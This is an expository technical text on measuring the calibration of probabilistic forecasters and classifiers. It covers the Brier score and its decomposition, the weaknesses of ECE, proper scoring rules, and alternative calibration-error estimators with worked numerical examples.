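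Brier (1950), a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* because he was concerned that forecasters were "playing the system" by giving the forecast that would score well instead of the one they believed. He illustrated the score, for which lower is better, with ten forecasts from a period in which it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.19, while always stating a 30% chance of rain would have scored 0.42 and always stating 20% would have scored 0.44.

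These numbers are twice what the modern formula gives because Brier added the squared differences for both "rain" and "no rain", so his version runs from 0 to 2. Papers on classifiers with many possible labels still use his version, so it helps to check the range before comparing Brier scores from two papers.

Brier also saw that good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. He noted that the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 and 1, so it matters how often the forecaster uses each part of the scale. In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, formalized this point by splitting the Brier score into separate terms for calibration and informativeness.

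DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) showed in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* that every proper score for yes/no events splits into a calibration part and a second part they link to "refinement". One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if the second can be imitated by adding randomness to the first one's forecasts. The least refined forecaster always states the base rate, and the most refined states only 0 or 1 and is always right. For many pairs, neither forecaster can be imitated this way from the other's forecasts, so refinement doesn't rank them. A strictly proper score does rank them, but the order can depend on which score is used.

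There are infinitely many proper scores. For the Brier score, an honest forecaster's expected score plotted against q is the curve q(1 − q), which rises from 0 to 0.25 and falls back to 0. Any smooth, strictly concave curve defines a strictly proper score in the same way. The expected score for stating p, as q varies, is the line tangent to the curve at p. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the general result to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, which covered events with finitely many outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) gave the complete result for forecasts of any kind of quantity in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a report that became a journal article in 2007. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended Murphy's split to every strictly proper score with any finite number of outcomes.

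### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

Suppose a system uses K different probabilities. It states P_k on n_k of the N items, and a share f_k of those items have outcome 1. Let ō be the base rate over all N items.

Within one group, the average Brier score is (P_k − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k). This is the algebra of the propriety proof again, with the observed frequency in place of q. Averaging over the groups gives

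Brier = Σ_k (n_k/N)(P_k − f_k)² + Σ_k (n_k/N) f_k(1 − f_k)

The first sum already measures miscalibration. The second still mixes two things, how unpredictable the events are and how well the system sorts them. To separate these, note that the f_k average to ō, and that a mean of squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance:

Σ_k (n_k/N) f_k² = ō² + Σ_k (n_k/N)(f_k − ō)²

Putting this into the second sum gives Murphy's result:

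Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ_k (n_k/N)(P_k − f_k)²
- resolution = Σ_k (n_k/N)(f_k − ō)²
- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

"Reliability" is a misleading name, since a high value means poor calibration. It is the square of the root-mean-square calibration error when each stated probability has its own bin. Resolution is high when the event is much more common after some stated probabilities than after others. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, so no forecaster can change it.

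Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a more practical reading of the decomposition's terms. It compares the original forecasts with two other sets for the same items. One set replaces each stated probability with the frequency observed for it, and the other always states the base rate. Reliability is how much the first replacement would improve the Brier score. Resolution is how much better those corrected forecasts score than the base rate. Uncertainty is the base rate's Brier score. A system therefore beats the base rate only if its resolution is larger than its reliability term.

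### How a forecaster can lower its ECE by giving less information

Take two equally large groups of items. The event happens on 70% of the first group and 30% of the second, so the base rate is 0.5 and the uncertainty 0.25. Here are four ways to forecast them, assuming enough items that sampling noise doesn't matter and no bin that mixes the two groups:

| Stated for the two groups | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Log loss |
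|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.632 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.765 |

The forecaster in the second row knows which group is riskier but is underconfident, and has an ECE of 0.10. The forecaster who doesn't distinguish between the groups has an ECE of 0, so anyone choosing by ECE would pick that one. Both proper scores rank the two in the opposite order. In the last row, overconfidence cancels the whole benefit of knowing the groups, and the Brier score is back at 0.25.

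The ECE also doesn't distinguish the constant forecaster in the first row from the forecaster in the third, which gives the true probabilities. With a limited number of items, the constant forecaster even has a lower expected ECE. Suppose there are 100 items in each group. The truthful forecaster's items fall in two bins of 100, and chance alone gives it an expected ECE of about 0.037. The constant forecaster has all 200 items in one bin and an expected ECE of about 0.026. The truthful forecaster's expected ECE is about 0.01 higher only because it uses two values instead of one.

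In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart point out that a forecaster can always make its calibration error arbitrarily small, and conclude that the Brier score is the way to identify expertise. They then show that a simple procedure can remove the miscalibration from any forecasts without losing the expertise in how those forecasts sort events. The procedure makes its corrections as the outcomes come in.

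### The score needs no bins, but its parts do

The average Brier score over a test set varies from one test to another, but unlike the ECE, it is an unbiased estimate of the score the system would get on unlimited items of the same kind. Splitting the score into parts brings back binning and its noise.

If every stated probability occurs only once, each f_k is either 0 or 1, so the reliability term equals the whole Brier score and the resolution equals the uncertainty. The system then appears to sort the items perfectly and to be wrong only in its numbers, whatever its actual skill. Milder forms of this error affect any small test. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that the split computed from a sample overstates how much recalibration could improve the score, because the observed frequencies reflect chance as well as the real pattern.

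Grouping the probabilities into bins reduces this problem but lets gaps cancel again. In the earlier example of a bin whose two gaps cancel (0.82 stated and 92% right, 0.88 stated and 78% right), the average Brier score is 0.1326. Perfect recalibration would lower it to 0.1226, so the true reliability term is 0.01. With the bin's averages, both 0.85, the reliability term is 0 and the other terms add up to 0.1275, which is 0.0051 less than the Brier score. Siegert attributes the difference to the binned formula describing a different set of forecasts, in which every item in the bin has a stated probability of 0.85. He would add the difference to the reliability term, while earlier work by Stephenson and colleagues added it to resolution. Siegert's choice recovers about half the miscalibration in this example, and neither choice recovers all of it. A reliability term should therefore be published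 with its binning rule, just as an ECE should.

### The constant-confidence predictor on a real classifier

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried the constant forecast on a real system, an image classifier tested on ImageNet. They measured its average accuracy on 10,000 images. On 40,000 others they kept every predicted label and replaced every confidence with that average. They compared the result with three established recalibration methods. All figures are multiplied by 100:

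| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.14 | 9.42 | 65.35 | 22.73 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14 | 2.59 | 56.83 | 21.95 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.82 | 4.53 | infinite | 24.13 |
| Histogram binning | 82.03 | 5.06 | infinite | 27.17 |
| Constant confidence | 85.14 | 0.18 | 144.66 | 27.51 |

On accuracy and ECE alone, the constant is easily the best option. Its ECE is one fourteenth of temperature scaling's, and its accuracy is the same as before because the labels haven't changed. Two alternatives to the standard ECE, one with a different binning scheme and one with smoothing, also gave 0.18, so a better estimator wouldn't have exposed the problem. The damage is clear in both proper scores, with the Brier score 21% worse than the original and the log loss more than twice as high.

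The log loss somewhat overstates the harm to the confidences, though. It depends on the probability given to the correct label, so Chidambaram and Ge had to give probabilities to the other 999 labels, and they split the remaining 15% equally among them. When the prediction is wrong, the correct label then has a probability of about 0.00015. The equal split accounts for about 1.03 of the total log loss of 1.45, and the constant confidence for only 0.42, so the equal split probably explains most of the increase.

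The isotonic regression row is more worrying because that method wasn't designed to game the metric. It halved the ECE, but accuracy fell and the Brier score got worse. A paper that reported only the ECE would show only the improvement. Chidambaram and Ge found that papers, even influential ones, commonly report little besides accuracy and ECE. Guo and colleagues, for example, gave the log loss only in an appendix. Chidambaram and Ge don't dispute what those papers found, and much of it has held up in later work.

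In *Clustered Calibration*, Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025) describe the same conflict for a method that recalibrates different kinds of items separately. They report that the ECE with fixed bins can rank such methods wrongly even when log loss and the Brier score improve. They also note that testing a method on the same bins it used to adjust probabilities is circular, because the test measures exactly what the method optimized. They compare methods mainly by proper scores and use the ECE for diagnosis.

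### Which numbers to report together

Chidambaram and Ge recommend first choosing a proper score to measure how good the predictions are, then reporting that score's calibration component along with accuracy. For the Brier score, this component is the squared calibration error, also called the reliability term. They prove that the ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, is not a component of any score of the kind they study, though it can still be a useful description.

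They also propose a reliability diagram with a band around the curve. The band is wide where the predictions lose a lot of their score for reasons other than miscalibration. The constant-confidence classifier looks perfect on the usual diagram, where it is a single point on the diagonal, but on theirs that point has a very wide band.

They also advise against computing the Brier score from the top answer's confidence alone when there are many possible labels. A classifier with 1,000 labels that is always wrong, and always has a confidence of 0.002, would get a confidence-only Brier score of 0.000004, which is almost perfect. Its full score over all labels would be about 1. But a language model that writes one answer and one confidence gives no probabilities for the other possible answers, so only the confidence-only score is available, and accuracy has to be reported with it.

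Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argue that researchers should use only the average of a proper score over the test set, not calibration metrics, to judge how good a system's probabilities are. If researchers report ECE and accuracy side by side, they say, readers can't tell which of two systems is better when one has the lower ECE and the other the lower error rate.

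Their case rests on what probabilities are for. People use them to make decisions, and a proper score measures the cost of the decisions that result. Say a hospital treats a patient when the stated probability of disease is above some threshold t. Treating a healthy patient costs t, and leaving a sick one untreated costs 1 − t. With these costs, treatment is the cheaper choice exactly when the true probability is above t. If a sick patient has a stated probability of p, the hospital makes the mistake at every threshold above p. The average cost over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

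∫ from p to 1 of (1 − t) dt = (1 − p)²/2

For a healthy patient, the same calculation gives p²/2. The Brier score is therefore twice the average cost of acting on the stated probabilities, with every threshold counted equally. Weighting each threshold by 1/(t(1 − t)), which is much larger near 0 and 1, gives log loss instead.

On this view, a miscalibrated system can work well, and can be more useful than a calibrated one that always states the base rate. Ferrer and Ramos keep calibration only as a tool for developers. They measure it by calibration loss, which is how much the proper score improves when a recalibration stage is added to the system. In the example with two groups, recalibrating the timid forecaster would lower its Brier score from 0.22 to 0.21, so the calibration loss is 0.01. A developer can see from this that recalibration is worth doing but would gain little, neither of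 which is clear from an ECE of 0.10. The recalibration stage has to be fitted on separate data, or the estimate will be too optimistic, as described above.

Their argument against choosing systems by ECE is convincing, but they go too far in saying that reporting calibration has no practical role when nobody can change the system. A doctor who sees only "90%" on a screen can't retrain the system, but can learn that its 90% means about 75% and act accordingly. An average score measures the overall loss from taking the numbers at face value, but doesn't show which numbers are off or in which direction.

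### When a good Brier score means little

A proper score combines miscalibration, discrimination and the base rate in one number, and the base rate can easily dominate. A forecaster who always states the base rate gets a Brier score of 0.25 when half the outcomes are 1 and 0.09 when a tenth are, despite knowing no more in the second case. The problem is worse for rare events. The usual response is to use a skill score, which compares a system with a reference forecast.

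When a model rates its own answers, the base rate is its accuracy, so a model can get a better Brier score by failing more often. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 1,000 four-option questions in each of 15 languages, using the probability of the chosen option as its confidence. Chinese had the worst ECE, 41.94%, but the second-best Brier score of the 14 non-English languages, 19.56%, behind Yoruba at 19.43%.

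The model got 23.1% of the Chinese questions right, which is slightly worse than guessing. The uncertainty is therefore 0.231 × 0.769, or 0.178. Subtracting this from the Brier score leaves reliability minus resolution, which is how much worse the model scores than it would if it always gave its overall accuracy as its confidence. A negative value means it scores better.

| Language | Accuracy | Reported ECE | Brier score | Uncertainty | Reliability − resolution |
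|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.612 | 0.046 | 0.176 | 0.237 | −0.061 |
| Spanish | 0.520 | 0.182 | 0.219 | 0.250 | −0.031 |
| French | 0.513 | 0.139 | 0.228 | 0.250 | −0.022 |
| Yoruba | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.194 | 0.199 | −0.005 |
| Chinese | 0.231 | 0.419 | 0.196 | 0.178 | +0.018 |
| Japanese | 0.430 | 0.284 | 0.273 | 0.245 | +0.028 |

By this measure, Chinese drops from second best of the 14 non-English languages to second worst, ahead of only Japanese. Its good Brier score came from low accuracy combined with low confidence. French has a worse Brier score, but the model's confidence in French helps predict which answers are right.

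Zhou and colleagues explain the Brier score in much the same way, and they advise against interpreting calibration metrics at all where accuracy is at or below chance. The reported ECE of 0.42 is harder to explain. The model's average confidence in Chinese was 23.2%, almost exactly its accuracy. Its AUROC was 50.6%, so its confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, and the resolution was presumably close to zero. The reliability term would then be about 0.018, and since the ECE can't exceed the square root of that term, it should be at most about 0.13.

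Zhou and colleagues also report an ECE of 39.77% and a Brier score of 6.23% for the model Mistral in Hindi. This confirms that something is wrong with the reported scores, because a Brier score can never be lower than the square of the ECE, which is 15.8% here. One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that they averaged the bins without weighting them by size, so that a bin with three answers counted as much as one with nine hundred. Whatever the cause, the disagreement between the two metrics in Chinese is probably smaller than it looks. The lesson about the Brier score still holds, because the decomposition doesn't depend on the ECE.

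### When proper scores disagree

If one calibrated forecaster is more refined than another, every strictly proper score ranks it higher. Bröcker points out that this is not guaranteed when the forecasts are miscalibrated, or when neither forecaster could imitate the other, so the ranking can then depend on which score is used.

The Brier score and log loss, both proper scoring rules, can rank two forecasters differently even when both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose the base rate is 0.5. Forecaster A states 0.7 on half the items and 0.3 on the rest. Forecaster B knows the outcome on 15% of the items, where it states 0 or 1, and states 0.5 on the other 85%. A has the better Brier score (0.210 against 0.2125), but B has the better log loss (0.589 against 0.611).

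Someone who acts on anything more likely than not should prefer A, who gives some guidance on every item. Someone who acts only when nearly certain should prefer B, because A's forecasts never go above 0.7. Log loss gives more weight to extreme thresholds for acting, such as this one, so B does better on it.

The two scores also conflict for the image classifier. Isotonic regression has a better Brier score than the constant confidence, 24.13 against 27.51, but its log loss is infinite because it gave some labels a probability of exactly zero and at least one of them was correct. An infinite penalty is defensible if people will stop checking a label once it has a probability of zero. If they will only compare the top few labels, the infinite log loss gives them almost no useful information, and the Brier score is the better guide. Evaluators should choose the score before they see the results,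 because the choice can determine which version wins.

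## Estimating calibration error without fixed bins

To measure calibration on its own, an evaluator has to estimate how often the event happens at each stated probability. Fixed bins are one of several ways to do this, which differ in how they combine items with similar stated probabilities.

The earlier example of two gaps that cancel inside a bin is a useful test case for all of them. Suppose a system states 0.82 half the time and 0.88 the other half, and is right 92% of the time when it states 0.82 and 78% of the time when it states 0.88. Its true calibration error is 0.10, but its ECE with ten equal-width bins is 0.

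### Isotonic regression

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, let the outcomes determine the bins. They assume only that the event never becomes less common as the stated probability rises. Their algorithm sorts the items by stated probability and starts with each value in its own group. It then merges two neighboring groups whenever the second has a lower observed frequency than the first.

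In this example, seven forecasts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. The frequency drops from 1 at 0.2 to 0 at 0.3, so these two forecasts merge into a group with a frequency of 1/2. The next outcome, 0, is below 1/2, so that forecast joins the group and the frequency becomes 1/3. No drops remain, so the recalibrated forecasts are 0 for the first item, 1/3 for the next three and 1 for the last three. Miscalibration is the improvement in the Brier score from this recalibration, here from 0.171 to 0.095, or 0.076.

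Dimitriadis and colleagues tried the method on rain forecasts for 86 days in Niamey, Niger. One set of forecasts gave very different reliability diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins, while isotonic regression gives only one diagram. The method also showed why a leading European weather model did badly there. The model's Brier score was 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always stating the base rate. Recalibration would have lowered it by 0.066, to 0.200, so the model's forecasts contained useful information about rain, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

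The estimated curve converges to the true one as the data grow if the true frequency rises with the stated probability, but the method can't detect a drop. In the test case, accuracy is lower at a stated probability of 0.88 than at 0.82, so the algorithm estimates it as 0.85 for both. It then reports a squared error of 0.005, about half the true value of 0.01.

The method also fits noise, because it uses the same outcomes to choose the recalibration and to score it. In the example with seven forecasts, a perfectly calibrated system stating the same probabilities would get an average Brier score of 0.171, the same as the original score. That score is therefore no evidence of miscalibration, yet the method gives an estimated calibration error of 0.076.

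### Kernel smoothing and distance from calibration

Another problem with the true calibration error is that tiny changes in the stated probabilities can change it enormously. If a system always states 0.5 and half the events happen, its error is 0. If it instead states 0.501 for the events that will happen and 0.499 for the others, its error is almost 0.5, even though each forecast has moved by only 0.001.

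Błasiok, Nakkiran and two colleagues proposed a more stable quantity, the distance from calibration, in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022). It is the smallest average change to the stated probabilities that would make the system perfectly calibrated. In the example, this distance is at most 0.001, because changing every forecast back to 0.5 is enough.

This distance is hard to measure. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing it exactly is NP-hard in general, so no fast method is known or expected. Two systems can also have the same stated probabilities and outcomes but different distances. According to *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), the largest distance that fits the data can be as much as four times the square root of the smallest. If the smallest is 0.0001, the largest could be 0.04.

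Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, therefore estimate a related quantity. For each item they take the outcome minus the stated probability, and spread this difference over nearby probabilities with a bell-shaped curve of width σ. Then they average the curves and measure the total area between the result and zero:

smECE_σ = ∫ | (1/n) Σ_i K_σ(t, f_i)(y_i − f_i) | dt

Here f_i is the stated probability, y_i is the outcome and K_σ is the curve. Differences of opposite sign cancel if they are close together compared with σ, so a wider curve removes more noise but also hides more real error. Błasiok and Nakkiran set σ to the value at which it equals the score. Only one value works, because the score never rises as σ grows.

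In the test case, this width and the score are both about 0.047. The score is closer to the true error than the binned ECE of 0, but less than half of it. The score is also larger than the distance from calibration, which is at most 0.03 because stating 0.85 on every item would make the system calibrated.

Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that the distance is at most smECE_σ + σ, and that smECE_σ is at most (1 + 1/σ) times the distance. For a score of 0.10 at their chosen width, the distance is therefore between 0.009 and 0.20. This range is wide, so the guarantee mainly rules out a near-zero score for a badly calibrated system and a high score for one that needs only tiny changes to become calibrated.

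*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* instead fixes σ at 0.05 to make its scores easier to compare with an ordinary ECE that uses bins of that width. Smoothed scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both chose σ in the same way.

### Cumulative differences

Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, avoid choosing a width by adding up the differences. They sort the n items by stated probability and compute, for each position k,

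C_k = (1/n) Σ_{j≤k} (y_j − f_j)

In a plot of C_k against k/n, the slope over any stretch is the average miscalibration of the items in that stretch. The graph is therefore roughly flat where the system is calibrated, falls where it is overconfident, and rises where it is underconfident.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It states a confidence of about 0.6 on half of them and gets 60% of those right. On the rest, it states about 0.9 and gets 80% right. The graph stays near zero for the first half and then falls with a slope of −0.1, ending at −0.05. Two summary measures are the largest distance from zero and the range from the lowest point to the highest, and both are about 0.05 here.

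The method makes it easy to check whether such a value could be due to chance. For a perfectly calibrated system, the final value has a standard deviation of

σ_n = √( Σ f_j(1 − f_j) ) / n

and in large samples the largest distance averages about 1.25σ_n and the range about 1.60σ_n. In the example σ_n is 0.0128, so a distance of 0.05 is 3.9 times σ_n. A perfectly calibrated system would get that far from zero only about once in 5,000 tests.

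Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues compared their method with binning on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. On the full set, the binned errors were fairly stable between 8 and 1,024 bins, but in each of the five image classes they examined, with about 1,300 photographs each, the errors varied enormously with the number of bins. They recommend cumulative measures as a standard, partly because these measures have no settings an analyst could adjust to get a better score.

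That is an advantage, but the measures don't give the average gap between confidence and accuracy. In the test case, the graph rises to 0.05 and returns to zero, so the range is half the true error. If the same gaps alternated over four stated values instead of two, the range would be 0.025.

### V-ECE: comparing a system with its best recalibration

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) treats calibration error as the score a system loses by not recalibrating its predictions optimally. With the Brier score, this loss is the reliability term, which is 0.01 in the test case.

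No single proper score gives the absolute gap in this way, as they prove. Their solution is to use a different proper score for each stated probability. For yes/no outcomes, the resulting calculation is simple:

1. Split the test items into five parts.
2. Fit a recalibration method on four of the parts.
3. For each item in the fifth part, check whether the method would raise or lower the stated probability f.
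4. If it would raise it, record y − f. If it would lower it, record f − y.
5. Repeat until every part has been held out once, then average all the recorded values.

Suppose the held-out part has 20 answers with a stated confidence of 0.9, of which 16 are right, and the recalibration method would lower 0.9 to 0.83. Each right answer contributes −0.1 and each wrong answer 0.9, so the average is 0.10, which is the gap between the stated confidence of 0.9 and the observed accuracy of 0.8. Any recalibrated value below 0.9 would give the same result.

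#### Why the estimate is a lower bound

Let q be the true frequency at a stated probability f. The recorded values average |q − f| if the recalibration method moves f in the right direction, and −|q − f| if it moves f in the wrong direction. The expected result therefore can't be higher than the true error, however bad the recalibration method is. For a perfectly calibrated system, the expected result is zero.

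This depends on holding items out, which statisticians call cross-fitting. The ordinary ECE also adds up signed differences, but it uses each bin's own outcomes to set the sign for that bin. The sign always makes the gap positive, so chance differences count as miscalibration.

The bound applies to the average over many possible test sets, so a single estimate can be too high. Berta and colleagues replace negative estimates with zero. This never makes an individual estimate less accurate, but it can raise the average slightly above the true error when that error is very small.

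V-ECE requires choosing a recalibration method instead of bins. In the test case, temperature scaling would move 0.82 and 0.88 in the same direction, so the two gaps would cancel and the estimate would be 0. A method that can raise one and lower the other would recover the full 0.10. The default version starts with temperature scaling and uses small decision trees to correct the remaining error.

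#### Why no estimator is unbiased

One might hope for an estimator that is right on average, but none exists for the absolute gap, even in a very simple case. Suppose a system always states 0.5 and the event's true frequency is θ, so the calibration error is |θ − 0.5|. An estimator based on n outcomes gives some value t_j when j of them are 1. Its average is

Σ_j t_j · C(n, j) · θ^j (1 − θ)^(n−j)

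where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of n. This is a polynomial in θ, so its graph is smooth. The graph of |θ − 0.5| has a sharp corner at 0.5, and no polynomial can match that, whatever the sample size.

With two outcomes, for example, the observed gap is 0.5 if they agree and 0 if they differ. When θ is 0.5, the true error is 0 but the average observed gap is 0.25. The squared error (θ − 0.5)² is a polynomial, so it has an unbiased estimator in this case, which is why the debiased estimator described earlier works for squared gaps.

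#### How it compares with other estimators

Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators for yes/no outcomes, including eight versions of V-ECE. They used the predictions of 176 real classifiers on tabular data, such as customer records. To have a known true error, they fitted a separate model to each classifier's past results, which gave a curve of actual frequency against stated probability. They treated this curve as the truth and drew three sets of new outcomes from it for each classifier.

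The paper's main text and its detailed tables disagree on several results, so only the broad pattern is reliable. For the absolute error, the default V-ECE was among the most accurate estimators, and its typical estimate was 84% of the true value. It overestimated the error in roughly a quarter to a third of tests, while the ordinary ECE and most other methods that fit and score on the same items did so in a large majority. For the squared error, V-ECE beats the debiased estimator according to the text, but the two are statistically tied in the table.

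V-ECE did worse at ranking classifiers by their absolute error. In the table, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true ones, compared with 0.78 for the smoothed ECE and 0.79 for the equal-width binned ECE. Estimators that overestimate the error of every classifier can still rank the classifiers correctly.

This design tests estimators on realistic predictions whose true calibration error is known exactly, a combination that neither real nor invented data provides alone. But noise from the fitting may make the curves more irregular than real ones. Most of the classifiers were also well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012, and none was a language model. The results therefore provide little evidence about large errors or about models that output only a few round numbers.

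### Testing whether an ECE is higher than chance

Simulation can show whether an observed ECE is higher than a perfectly calibrated system would get by chance. The evaluator keeps the stated probabilities and draws a new outcome for each item, so that an item with a stated probability of 0.8 has an 80% chance of outcome 1. The evaluator then computes the ECE with the original bins and repeats both steps several thousand times. The share of simulated ECEs at least as high as the observed one is the p-value.

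Take 200 answers from a model that uses four confidence levels:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Expected right | Actually right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 27 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 35 | 33 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 37 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 42 | 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.055. With so few values, exact binomial probabilities can replace the simulation. A perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of 0.046 and would reach 0.055 or more in about 34% of tests, so the observed ECE is no evidence of miscalibration. The p-value would fall below 5% only if the ECE were at least 0.085. With 2,000 answers and the same gaps, chance alone would produce an average ECE of only about 0.015 and would almost never produce 0.055.

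The ECE also doesn't reflect that all four gaps are in the same direction. The model got 139 answers right, but its confidence levels implied 150. If the model were calibrated, a difference at least this large in either direction would have a probability of about 8%. A test of overall overconfidence is therefore more sensitive here than a test of the ECE, but the evaluator has to choose between them before seeing the data.

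Dimitriadis and colleagues use the same kind of simulation to draw a band around the diagonal of a reliability diagram, showing how far a calibrated system's curve would typically stray. They caution that the method treats items as independent. If ten questions are about the same passage, their outcomes tend to be correlated, and chance gaps will be larger than in the simulation.

### A confidence interval for the squared error

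A p-value doesn't show how large the error is. In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) give a confidence interval for the squared error. For each pair of items in a bin, they multiply the two differences y − f, then average the products. Because the items are independent, their noise averages out of the products, which leaves the squared average gap. If all the items in a bin have the same stated probability, the result equals the debiased estimator's.

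The noise in the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of items for a miscalibrated system, but faster for a perfectly calibrated one, whose true error is zero. The usual formula for a confidence interval is therefore wrong for a perfectly calibrated system, and the interval can also include impossible negative values. Sun and colleagues adjust the interval to avoid negative values and include zero only if the estimate is below a threshold based on how much it would vary for a calibrated system. For a two-class classifier tested on 1,000 items, with ten equal bins between 0.5 and 1, a 95% interval includes zero if the estimated root-mean-square error is below about 0.037.

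Many researchers get error bars with the bootstrap, which recomputes the score on random resamples of the test items. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, bootstrap intervals contained the true error less often than they should have, especially when the error was small.

Sun and colleagues' interval still uses bins. The proof also assumes that the actual frequency changes smoothly with the stated probability, and that stated probabilities cover the whole possible range, which is not true of a language model that uses a few round numbers. Sun and colleagues suggest that a developer whose interval includes zero can argue that the model is indistinguishable from a calibrated one. This argument is weak when the test is small, because even a badly calibrated model may then get an interval that includes zero. The upper end of the interval is more informative because it shows how large the error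 could plausibly be.

### Which method to use

No estimator is best for every purpose. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that supplied the classifiers for the V-ECE comparison, says that no estimator is widely regarded as satisfactory among calibration researchers. It ranks recalibration methods by how much they improve the Brier score, because binned estimators favour recalibration methods that use bins, and smoothed estimators might favour smooth methods.

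For a single system, V-ECE is a reasonable way to measure the size of the absolute error, and a cumulative plot shows where on the scale the error lies. For a language model that states only a few values, grouping items by value is still simpler, and the simulation test works there too.

All of these methods estimate the error for the mix of questions in the test. The model in the first section had an error of 0.15 when half the questions were hard and 0.03 when one in ten was. If it were tested on 10,000 questions, half of them hard, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.14 to 0.16, which is far from 0.03. A larger test with the same mix would only narrow the interval around 0.15.

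## How pooling groups of items hides miscalibration

The mix of questions in a test can hide a model's calibration errors as well as change their size. If a model is underconfident on one kind of question and overconfident on another, the two errors can cancel when an evaluator pools the questions.

### Two groups whose errors cancel

Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.76 on easy questions and gets 90% of them right. On hard questions it states 0.74 and gets 60% right. It is underconfident by 0.14 on the easy questions and overconfident by 0.14 on the hard ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, its mean confidence and its accuracy are both 0.75. Leaving sampling noise aside, the ECE depends on whether a bin edge happens to fall between 0.74 and 0.76:

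| Equal-width bins | Where 0.74 and 0.76 fall | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | both in 0.70 to 0.80 | 0 |
| 15 | both in 0.733 to 0.80 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.70 to 0.75 and 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.14 |
| 30 | both in 0.733 to 0.767 | 0 |

An evaluator who tried 10, 15 and 30 bins would get 0 each time and might reasonably think the result was robust.

The mixture matters just as much. Let h be the share of hard questions, with both kinds in one bin. The mean confidence is 0.76 − 0.02h and the accuracy is 0.90 − 0.30h, so

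ECE = | 0.28h − 0.14 |

The pooled calibration error is 0.14 when every question is easy, 0.07 when a quarter are hard, 0 when half are, 0.07 when three quarters are, and 0.14 when all are. The model is off by 0.14 on both kinds of question throughout, but in opposite directions, so mixing them cancels some or all of the error.

The question mix also changes the direction of the error. With a quarter of the questions hard, the model looks underconfident by 0.07, and with three quarters hard, it looks overconfident by 0.07. A developer who used the easier test to recalibrate the model would raise its confidence by 0.07, which would increase its overconfidence on hard questions from 0.14 to 0.21.

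Twenty bins reveal the problem only because the model's confidence differs slightly between the two kinds of question. If the model stated 0.75 on every question, its confidence would be too high by 0.15 on one kind and too low by 0.15 on the other, but its true calibration error would be 0, so finer bins, better estimators and more data would not reveal the problem.

### Pooling can hide error but can't create it

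The true calibration error of a pooled test is never larger than the weighted average of the errors in its groups. To see why, take all the items with stated probability v. Let π_g be the share of them that belong to group g, and let q_g be how often the event happens among those. The frequency for all of them together is Σ_g π_g q_g. Since the shares add up to 1,

v − Σ_g π_g q_g = Σ_g π_g (v − q_g)

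By the triangle inequality, the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes:

| v − Σ_g π_g q_g | ≤ Σ_g π_g | v − q_g |

Now average both sides over all items. The left side becomes the pooled error. The right side becomes the average of the group errors, with each group weighted by its share w_g of the whole test:

pooled error ≤ Σ_g w_g × (error in group g)

The pooled error equals the average of the group errors when, at each stated probability, no group is overconfident while another is underconfident. The groups' errors can still differ in size, and the groups can all be overconfident at one stated probability and all underconfident at another. The condition always holds if the groups never share a stated probability. For example, if the stated probability is 0.76 for every item in one group and 0.74 for every item in the other, the pooled error and the average of the group errors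 are both 0.14. If it is 0.75 for every item in both groups, the pooled error is 0 and the average of the group errors is 0.15.

The pooled error is therefore zero if every group has zero error, but also if the groups' gaps cancel out at every stated probability. A high pooled error is more informative. If it is 0.10, at least one group has an error of 0.10 or more, however the evaluator divides the items.

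The same proof works for the ECE if all groups use the same bins. But splitting a test leaves fewer items in each group, and the extra noise raises the groups' scores, so they can be worse than the pooled score even when pooling has hidden no miscalibration.

### Calibration within groups and multicalibration

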